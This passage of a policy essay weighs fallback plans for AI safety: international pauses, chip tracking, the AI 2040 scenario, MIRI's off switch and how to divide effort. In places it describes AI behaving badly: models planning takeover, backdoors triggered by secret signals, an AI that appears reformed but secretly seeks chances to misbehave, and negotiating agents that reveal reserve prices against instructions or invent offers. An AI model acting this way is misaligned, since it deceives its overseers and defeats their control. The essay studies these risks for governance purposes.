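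Shulman also thinks restraint is worth more later. Once AI is speeding up its own development, six months for safety work instead of two could make an enormous difference, and clear evidence of AI's power would make politicians more willing to act. A voluntary pause too early might use up that willingness and help the least worried companies get ahead. This is a good reason to delay a pause, but not to delay preparing for one. Shulman thinks the best outcome might be an international deal that controls the pace of progress just as AI takes over AI research, and somebody would have to negotiate it in time.

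### Evidence that both sides can see

Shulman told Patel in 2023 that governments would have a lot to gain from such a deal if the danger is real. If an intelligence explosion carries a 10% risk of disaster, and stretching it from a few months to two or three years would avert that disaster, the delay is clearly worthwhile. But governments might not notice the risk, or might not know whether their rivals take it seriously.

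Shulman therefore wants experiments that show whether AIs would seize control if they could. He said it would be "doubly beneficial" for researchers to discover that a model was planning a takeover. Each government would have more reason to slow down, and would also expect its rival to cooperate because neither wants an AI to overthrow it.

In the earlier example of two states choosing whether to pause or race, a state that valued racing alone at 7 did better to pause if it thought its rival was more than 40% likely to pause. If an experiment showed that the winner would probably lose control of its AI, and the value of racing alone fell to 3, that threshold would fall to about 22%. The rival would have seen the same experiment, so the state would also have reason to think its rival was more likely to pause.

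This effect relies on evidence of misalignment, so it weakens as alignment improves. Shulman noted that people may round a 1% or 0.1% risk down to zero and go ahead. By then, governments might have had time to set up ways to monitor each other, and to learn through repeated dealings that cheating has consequences. But if a developer suddenly announced that it had solved alignment, much of the shared fear would disappear at once. People also need to run the experiments before aligned AI exists, because their purpose is to warn people about misaligned AI.

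### How well can AI negotiate?

AI systems can already bargain reasonably well in experiments. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition that produced over 120,000 transcripts, in which several established findings about human negotiators also held for AI agents. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents using GPT-4o could gain about as much from bargaining as people did. But people cared more about fairness, while the agents tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted, a tendency an opponent could exploit.

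Some smaller models gave away even more. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers using three small OpenAI models often revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. One small model also invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. All these models are far behind today's best, so such mistakes may not last.

Later experiments are a little closer to diplomacy. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people played a game of conquest against AI agents. Each player had a secret objective and could make private deals that nobody was obliged to keep. People were significantly less reliable partners than the AI agents. They also bargained harder, accepting deals without a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the agents. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents represented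 nations and sent each other one short, non-binding message before each decision. The messages made the agents' dealings more stable.

Encouragingly, AI agents were more reliable than people, at least in a game. But a state's AI is only as reliable as the people who instruct it, and a government that lost out because its AI was too honest could replace it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that expert forecasters still outperformed the best language models. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Shulman pointed out that they can't get unlimited practice at predicting world events. Researchers can train an AI on predictions about millions of lives, but there is only one world history to learn from. Treaties between superpowers are rare, so an AI with an excellent record on other questions might have almost no record of predicting whether such a treaty would hold.

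### What cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can put off most preparation for problems that will probably come late, such as those caused by advanced nanotechnology. They want people to start early if a problem will arrive before AI can manage it, if an opportunity to deal with it will soon disappear, or if the preparation takes years.

A coup is the clearest example of a problem that could come too early for aligned AI to solve. A small group might seize power with AI that is far from superintelligent. Nobody could then ask a later, wiser AI to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. Early decisions can also last a long time. The main treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, so rules that states agree on now for space or autonomous weapons could still apply during an intelligence explosion.

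Waiting for AI's help sometimes requires an agreement too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that states could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, so that AI can help people decide how to share those systems before anyone claims them. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* describes a more ambitious option, in which people build human-level AI and use its help to settle the main philosophical questions before they build superintelligence. This might produce better answers than anyone could give today, but somebody would have to make every developer stop at human level.

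Monitoring AI chips is an example of work with a long lead time. Aligned AI might design much better monitoring, but manufacturers would still have to build it into new chips, and inspectors would have to find the old ones. Suppose the number of AI chips doubles every year and nobody throws any away. If manufacturers make every new chip easy to monitor from today, one chip in eight will lack this feature three years from now. That share rises to one in four if they start a year later, and to one in two if they start two years later. AI could help trace the older chips, but this would be harder without records of who bought them. The software that analyses the monitoring data can wait, because it is easier to replace.

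A developer needs to set rules on who may direct its AI before the AI is powerful enough to help anyone seize control. Shulman wants rival political factions to jointly audit the motives of powerful AI systems, and a large majority to approve them. He thinks an AI should refuse to help with a coup and resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a hard case in which a president orders an AI to do something that may violate the constitution. Somebody has to decide in advance how certain the AI must be that such an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

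AI could help find and test such cases. But almost everyone can agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, and that agreement will be harder to reach once it is clear who could take over. Asking the developer's own AI who should control it is also unreliable, because its answer may depend on who trained it.

An agreement between rival states might also be easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose each country values a share *s* of the world's resources at $\sqrt{s}$, so that each extra bit is worth less than the last. Winning everything is then worth 1. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything can expect 0.2 from racing, but a guaranteed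 20% share is worth about 0.45. Its rival can expect 0.8 from racing, but a guaranteed 80% share is worth about 0.89. Both countries therefore do better by signing. Once one country has won everything, it has no selfish reason to sign.

The winner would also gain by breaking an agreement it had signed, so the agreement has to be binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help countries make commitments they can't break, but this help might come only after one side has won. The two countries could settle the terms and some basic checks early, then improve the checks as AI improves. That seems more realistic than waiting for perfect enforcement of an agreement that the winner will no longer want.

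The same timing problem affects *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the scenario relies on a US–China deal to pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion. Weaker AI could help draft the deal, but the deal would have to be in force before anyone had a superintelligence to consult.

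### Whose adviser is it?

Rival countries can use AI to settle a dispute only if they believe what it tells them. Shulman thinks this should be fairly easy once AI technology is mature, because each country can train its own AI adviser. If these separately trained advisers give the same answer, everyone has good reason to believe it.

He thinks it will be much harder while one country or company has a large lead. Those behind can't easily judge the leader's AI, and the leader may not want to give them a copy, because much of its bargaining power comes from that AI. The single-developer strategy is meant to create this situation. The company would have the world's best adviser, but the governments it most needed to persuade would have little reason to trust its advice.

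Even if the leader did give its rivals a copy of the AI, they might not be able to tell whose interests it served. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal. Shulman compared this to the Windows operating system, which Russia or China can search for hidden weaknesses without being sure of finding them all. Access to the training data would help but might not be enough. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to assess the integrity of AI negotiators as an open question. Proof that the adviser was aligned with its developer would not reassure rivals, because they fear that it serves the developer's interests over theirs.

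Shulman's partial solution is for the weaker side's AI to cross-examine the stronger side's. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so strict rules of evidence might prevent even a much more capable AI from lying undetected. This could work well for a calculation or a technical claim about a monitoring device. It would help less with a choice between two acceptable treaties, because the stronger AI could tell the truth about both while steering the talks towards the one that favoured its owner.

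### Faster research, slower judgement

AI could also bring on the problems faster than it helps people solve them. One reader raised this with Karnofsky, imagining roughly human-level aligned AI that is much better at making AI more capable than at alignment research or helping people coordinate. Karnofsky agreed this was a major concern.

Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but negotiations only twice as fast. A treaty that would have taken two years now takes one, but in that year AI advances as much as it would have in ten years at the old pace. By the time the treaty is finished, the systems it covers may already be obsolete.

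Another reader doubted that a lack of wisdom was the main problem. They argued that conflicts arise because people think they are competing for limited resources, and that the solution is to find deals that benefit both sides. The first reader replied that Russia and Ukraine are both rich in natural resources, and that a war over Taiwan would destroy trade that benefits everyone involved. An AI can find a deal that makes both countries in a conflict richer, but their leaders may care more about national pride.

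Leaders could also use AI to avoid hearing things they dislike. Shulman worried that a regime might use it to make officials more loyal, until its leaders came to believe their own propaganda. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world, but it may not do so before the most important decisions are made.

AI advice also can't help officials who lack access to it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove such obstacles and train their staff early. They also want researchers to start collecting the data and building the tools that would make AI useful sooner for forecasting and policy. They argue that during an intelligence explosion, gaining even a few months could determine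 whether AI is ready to help by the time a problem arrives.

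## What would a Plan B contain, and how much of it exists?

At the end of 2026, most of a Plan B has not been put into practice. Some companies have promised to let outsiders inspect their work, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. But no international agreement limits how powerful AI may become, and nobody has built the inspection system that such a limit would need.

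A complete Plan B would let rival developers slow down together and let outsiders check what they are doing. Governments would know where the AI chips are, agree on limits and be able to halt development quickly. The plan would also need defences against people who misuse existing AI.

### Deals between developers

A company that slows down alone may lose its place within weeks, so an obvious first step is for the leading companies to slow down together. American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and two companies that agree to delay their next models are keeping products off the market, much as a cartel does. A safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because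 low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

Some kinds of cooperation are much safer under antitrust law. Companies can publish safety research, and each can decide for itself to follow a public standard. A law that made every leading company wait would also avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but it would have to word the exemption carefully, or the companies could use it to shut out a new competitor.

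In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The second step runs into antitrust law and needs willing partners. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

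### Outside auditors

Outside evaluators already examine AI companies, but the companies largely decide what the evaluators see. A staff member at METR describes this problem in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance why each question mattered, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the information or discuss it with one another.

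A friend of the METR staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. The method can confirm a suspicion but is bad at finding problems nobody has thought of.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow up on surprises. METR's first attempt involved a single employee, who for three weeks couldn't tell even his manager how it was going. OpenAI's agreement with four outside assessors is larger, but OpenAI still controls what they can see and publish. Evaluators would be much more useful to a Plan B if they could warn a regulator without the company's permission.

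### Finding and watching the chips

An agreement between states also needs verification that each side keeps its promises. Most proposals focus on the specialised chips that frontier AI needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that nobody uses known chips for forbidden work.

New chips are relatively easy to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to an approved data centre. If a factory refused to let them in, the parties to the agreement could try to cut off its supply of equipment.

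Inspectors could watch known chips with cameras and with meters for power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of a data centre's declared work and check that the results matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, using a method that doesn't require two rivals to trust the same processor. If these checks left too much doubt, inspectors could have the power cut.

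Finding hidden chips is the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but has located the data centres of only 15%. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and governments could learn much more from sales records, spies and whistleblowers. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but they may miss smaller ones.

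This will matter more as AI becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that number halves every year. In four years it would take 6,250, few enough to fit in a building that satellites might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks do. Limits on research could slow the gains in efficiency, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors can only review work done on chips they monitor. A government could still develop better methods in a small secret data centre and use them there.

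Governments could test some of these methods now by using them to enforce American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which a smuggler couldn't do. Another method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer comes back within two milliseconds of the request can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Delaying the answer would only make the chip seem farther away. The method shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

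### AI 2040

The most detailed plan for an agreement is probably the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American government makes only good choices, while China behaves as the project expects it would in reality.

The project calls its agreement "Plan A", which reverses Wagner's labels. Its "Plan B" means sabotaging rivals to gain time, and its Plan C, "Burn the Lead", is closest to the single-developer strategy. The order reflects a different priority, because the project treats a leading company's attempt to manage alone as a fallback if diplomacy fails.

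Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, explains how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) adds some details from the scenario itself. The main steps are these:

1. After several alarming advances in AI, an American president proposes joint regulation to China. Both countries declare their data centres and stop training new models.
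2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies have to publish their algorithms, though not their models' weights. The two governments raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AIs about as able as the best human experts. These AIs work on alignment inside data centres built to stop them from escaping.
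5. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly by using Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records. If the other 1.5% were all in secret projects, those projects would have about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, enough to fill 30 sites just small enough for satellites to start missing them. The project calculates that a secret effort on this scale would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

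The scenario punishes cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". China puts its new data centres in Canada, and the United States puts its new ones in Mongolia. Each country's chips are then within easy reach of its rival, and both countries lose their chips if the deal collapses.

Alexander also explains that the plan doesn't stop AI for 50 years because arms agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. A long pause also gives secret projects more time, so the AI Futures Project wants to use the pause to solve alignment before the deal fails.

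The plan makes some large assumptions. Governments have to come to believe that superintelligence is near and dangerous. The equipment for monitoring data centres, which Alexander thinks would take a year or two to get ready, has to work. AIs of roughly human ability have to do honest and useful alignment research while people keep them contained. And the American government has to overrule American AI companies, which the AI Futures Project expects to oppose the deal strongly.

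### What its critics say

Some critics reject the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he doesn't believe it, and so the plan seems so implausible to him that he doesn't know where to start. Mowshowitz disagrees, but accepts that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose the plan.

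In a critique for Forethought, Tom Davidson accepts the premise but worries about what happens if the deal breaks down. He notes that the plan holds back software while the world keeps building data centres, so total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so the longer the deal lasted, the more dangerous its collapse would be.

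The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence stops a country from attacking because it fears losing its own cities, whereas here a similar fear would stop it from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. Suppose China would lose 40 units of value by destroying everyone's data centres, and 100 in a catastrophe that destroying them would prevent. It should act only if it thinks a catastrophe is more than 40% likely. If its economy came to depend so heavily on AI that the loss from destroying data centres rose to 70, the threshold would rise to 70%, and it might have only hours to decide.

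Davidson would prefer to ban new data centres and chip factories at first, and let software improve slowly. This would make a sudden explosion in AI capabilities less dangerous, but better software is easier for secret projects to steal. He also acknowledges that adding computing power is probably a safer way to make AI more capable, since developers could use large models that reason in readable text. His best argument is that governments could allow more data centres later if needed, but nobody would want to demolish valuable ones already built.

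*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan doesn't say how the two countries would settle disagreements. In one episode, Chinese regulators approve of a new kind of AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree. Neither country is likely to give its rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing what steps would come first. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one. That may be true once the deal exists, but it doesn't explain why a government would sign it.

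The same critique also raises concerns about surveillance. Nearly all AI would run in data centres that governments could monitor, and by then most business and politics might pass through AI. Only about one-millionth of the maximum computing power the plan allows would carry the strongest privacy guarantee. The author who replied said the plan could still work with a much larger private share, and asked whether the alternatives would be any less intrusive. A private company with an unmatched AI could also spy on its users, but it would not have a government's police powers.

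*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) makes what may be the most serious objection. The plan attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those terms would make Washington refuse. A deal that protected America's lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Better inspections can show whether each side is complying, but they don't settle what each side gets.

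The AI Futures Project replies that the alternatives are worse. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the forecasters involved, doesn't think the plan is likely to happen, but he thinks verification and openness would be useful even if governments copied only part of it. That seems right for chip tracking and outside audits, but less convincing for compute destruction, where a half-built system could leave one country able to hurt the other without making either safer.

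### An off switch

MIRI's researchers want a more complete stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, and eventually use it to halt frontier development. In the second, the US government races to build superintelligence and take control of AI worldwide. The third, "Light-Touch", is much like the present, with private companies in charge. In the fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows:

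| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The US National Project is the single-developer strategy with a government in charge. Barnett and Scher list what it would have to do: stay ahead of other countries, prevent theft, avoid war, align its AI, turn its advantage into lasting control, and stop its own leaders from seizing power. These requirements are close to that strategy's six premises. Barnett and Scher consider the project reckless, mainly because they think it would probably fail to align its AI.

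The table shows how dangerous each scenario would be, not how likely people are to bring it about. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to arrange. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 5%, but an attempt to arrange one has only a 10% chance of success. The attempt would then lower the chance of catastrophe to 36.5%. That is a large benefit for a diplomatic campaign, if a failed attempt doesn't make anything worse.

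Barnett and Scher ask governments to build an off switch for AI before deciding whether to use it. People who disagree about the risk of misaligned AI might still want a way to stop terrorists from using AI or to shut down an AI that has escaped. An emergency shutdown would be only the first stage, since a halt might have to last for decades. Barnett and Scher admit that governments could abuse this power, and they want several countries to share control of it.

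Companies can already stop their own training runs, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2026. A government could probably stop a project in its own country by ordering it to shut down or cutting off its electricity. No institution can do this worldwide. One proposal is to design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code permitting them to continue, so that inspectors wouldn't have to visit every data centre. Manufacturers would have to build this in well before an emergency, and someone would have to keep hackers from stealing the codes.

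A halt and *AI 2040* share most of their early steps, including chip tracking and a pause in training. They differ on how long the pause should last and whether to build more capable AI during it. The AI Futures Project thinks a full halt might collapse within about a decade. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and continue anyway, but he hopes that an attempt at *AI 2040* would produce enough evidence of danger to convince leaders to stop. The choice therefore depends on whether treaties or alignment methods are more likely to fail. Governments could do several years of useful work before having to choose.

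A halt would do little about AI that people can already download. Better software security and limited early access for defenders help against cyberattacks, but Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about biological weapons, which they think are much easier to make than to defend against. *AI 2040* recommends substantial biological defences but puts prevention first. It would ban releasing the weights of the most capable models.

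### What is binding

The agreements of 2026 cover more of this than anyone could have expected a year earlier, but most of them are promises.

| Measure | State at the end of 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies themselves |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies in September | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties for developers of general-purpose models | The European Commission |
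| Illinois audit law | State law | Illinois |
| American chip export controls | Law, tightened in November | The US government |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, with details still open in mid-November | Nobody |

In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. It could still be useful if it gave auditors regular access, because a company that later shut them out would have to explain why.

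The EU's AI Act has more force. It allows the European Commission to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026. They cover American companies that want to sell in Europe, but it is much less clear how far they cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. Like Illinois, the EU cannot inspect data centres in China.

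Export controls are binding too, but China never agreed to them. They help the United States keep its lead, and the records they produce could later help inspectors find chips. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, which American officials would find harder to track.

### Did the US–China dialogue meet?

In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying "in November". The two governments also used different names for the technology, since Trump prefers "super intelligence".

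On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on the results, mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no exchange of testing methods. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the summit, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* (2026).

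Bessent described the main result as an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the Reuters report doesn't mention one, so that claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

The military agreement is the two leaders' most concrete promise. It is welcome but would be hard to check, because weapons are much harder to inspect than a large data centre. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found workable ways to verify some AI agreements but warned that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A country would have to let its rival examine the weapons it might use against that rival.

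### Is an agreement out of reach?

Sceptics can find plenty of support in the events of 2026. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days before he met Xi, his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

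China's position doesn't fit the existing plans well either. Xi has called for international cooperation and said that AI must stay under human control, but he also promotes open-source AI, partly as an alternative to costly Western systems for developing countries. *AI 2040* would ban releasing the weights of the most capable models. China may also feel less need for a deal than the plan assumes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies.

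There has also been some progress toward coordination. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for a slower pace, and both companies gave up some development time. The American and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026, put AI on the agenda and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Even Trump warned in his Shenzhen speech that "we have to be careful". Mowshowitz notes that the American government's response to Claude Mythos Preview would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

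This shows that the two governments' positions can change quickly after a shock, though not that either is close to accepting a limit on AI. Today's politics are therefore a poor guide to what will be possible after a worse incident. Alexander makes a similar argument, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises, when the people with a plausible plan ready get their way. But a crisis might also make each side race harder, for example if an AI attack looked like the work of a foreign state.

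Governments can prepare for a better outcome without agreeing to any limit yet. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. American and Chinese engineers could start by testing monitoring equipment at a data centre that does no secret work. Both governments would then learn of any failures before they had to rely on the equipment.

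## How should effort be divided between the two?

Money and skilled people are limited, so anyone who funds this work or chooses a career in it has to compare the two strategies. Someone who trusts the single-developer strategy would put more people on alignment research and on protecting the leading company's AI from theft. They would also want careful people to take jobs at that company, where they could influence how it uses its lead. Someone who doubts the strategy would rather hire policy experts, diplomats and campaigners, along with engineers who can work out how to verify an agreement.

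### A simple model

Let *p* be the chance that the single-developer strategy succeeds, and *q* the chance that Plan B saves the situation if it doesn't. The chance of a good outcome is

$$p + (1-p)q.$$

Work that raises *p* only matters if Plan B would have failed, so a small gain in *p* is worth 1 − *q* times its size. Work that raises *q* only matters if the single-developer strategy fails, so a small gain in *q* is worth 1 − *p* times its size. If the same effort could produce a gain of Δ*p* or a gain of Δ*q*, Plan B is the better choice when

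$$(1-p)\,\Delta q > (1-q)\,\Delta p.$$

The six premises of the single-developer strategy give a rough estimate of *p*. If each independently has a 90% chance of being true, *p* is about 0.53. At 80% each, it is about 0.26. Suppose *q* is 0.1. To be equally useful, Plan B work then has to raise *q* about 1.9 times as much as work on the single-developer strategy would raise *p* if *p* is 0.53, and about 1.2 times as much if *p* is 0.26.

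In this example, Plan B is so unlikely to work that adding a percentage point to *p* raises the overall chance of success by almost a full point. Adding a point to *q* raises it by less than half a point, because the fallback is needed only 47% of the time.

Low odds for the single-developer strategy are also a weaker argument for Plan B than they seem. If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.05, raising either by one percentage point is worth almost the same. So a pessimist about alignment who wants to work on treaties has to believe that this work would raise *q* more than alignment research would raise *p*.

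### Where the model fails

The premises aren't independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable, with all six premises certain to hold, or unfavourable, with each having an 80% chance. Each premise still has a 90% chance overall, but *p* rises from 0.53 to 0.63, and Plan B work now has to move *q* about 2.4 times as far. The same conditions could also affect *q*. Very fast AI progress, for example, would give a company less time for safety work and governments less time to negotiate, so the conditions that make Plan B necessary might also make it less likely to work.

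Some failures also leave nobody to carry out Plan B. If half of the ways the strategy could fail are immediately fatal, and Plan B would work in 20% of the rest, *q* is only 0.1. Preventing the fatal failures, perhaps by persuading a company to stop sooner, could then raise *q* more than improving the treaty would.

Two plans protect people best when they depend on different things. If each has a 30% chance of success and they are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one works. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30%. This is the idea behind calls for "breadth-first" plans in AI safety. A depth-first plan fails if any one of its steps fails, whereas a breadth-first plan includes actions that still work when the assumptions behind the others are false.

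By this standard, some Plan Bs are better fallbacks than others. *AI 2040* relies on AIs of roughly human ability to do alignment research honestly, and a company with a short lead would probably rely on them too. If those AIs were misleading everyone, both plans could fail for the same reason. A long halt to AI development wouldn't depend on them, though it would have to last longer.

In the model, Plan B also matters only after the first plan has failed. MIRI wants the agreement first, so that researchers have more time to solve alignment. A treaty that works would then raise *p* as well, and the model would understate its value. Work on one plan can also harm the other. Suppose *p* is 0.53 and *q* is 0.1, and a new safety standard raises *q* by four points but lowers *p* by two because it slows only the careful companies. The chance of a good outcome rises only from 57.7% to 57.9%.

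### Work that serves both

Some work raises both *p* and *q*. Starting from the same values, a project that adds two points to each does about as much good as one that adds three points to *p* alone. So people who disagree about the two plans can still agree to fund quite a lot of work.

Information security may be the best example of work that helps both. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Karnofsky argued that a handful of very good security staff could make it difficult and unreliable for a state to steal a powerful AI, and that even making the theft take months would make a huge difference. The delay would keep the AI in the leading company's hands for longer. It would also help a treaty, because an agreement among the few holders of powerful AI is much less useful if others can steal the AI. But if Plan B relies on states being able to sabotage one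 another's projects, good security would work against it by making sabotage harder.

Convincing demonstrations of danger also help both sides. In Karnofsky's hypothetical example of an especially convincing one, researchers train a system out of its bad behaviour and it appears to become extremely well behaved, but when they look inside, they find it checking every situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. Alignment researchers would learn that their training had failed, and governments would have a much stronger reason to set limits.

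Alignment research serves both plans if it produces methods that take few extra resources to use. In 2021, a member of the effective altruism community asked others what to prioritise if AI progress turned out to be slow and spread among many developers. The questioner had for years expected a fast takeoff led by one project, which had suggested clear priorities, and had much less idea what to do in this other case. One reply was that alignment research should be near the top of the list either way, with the aim of making safe AI take as few extra resources as possible to build. A careful developer would then be less likely to lose a race with one winner, and if there were many developers, each would be more likely to agree to use the safer methods. Asking every company for 1% more training time might work, but asking for 100 times the computing power and three more years of tests probably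 wouldn't.

The questioner still thought that races to cut corners would get harder to stop as more developers joined. This seems right, because a method that needs little extra time or computing power makes cooperation easier but doesn't guarantee it. Research that needs a great deal of both might help a company that is far ahead, but could be almost useless to one with rivals a few weeks behind.

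### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI moved its focus to Plan B after spending most of its history on technical research. It began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", and the institute began scaling back its research. It spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it began prioritising policy and public communication over research.

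MIRI's reasons, summarised in its *April 2024 Newsletter*, were that it had become less hopeful about alignment research and more hopeful about governments. In terms of the model, it had decided that more of its own research would hardly change *p*, and that *q* had become easier to change. One encouraging sign was a 2023 US Senate forum, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone to estimate the chance that AI leads to doomsday.

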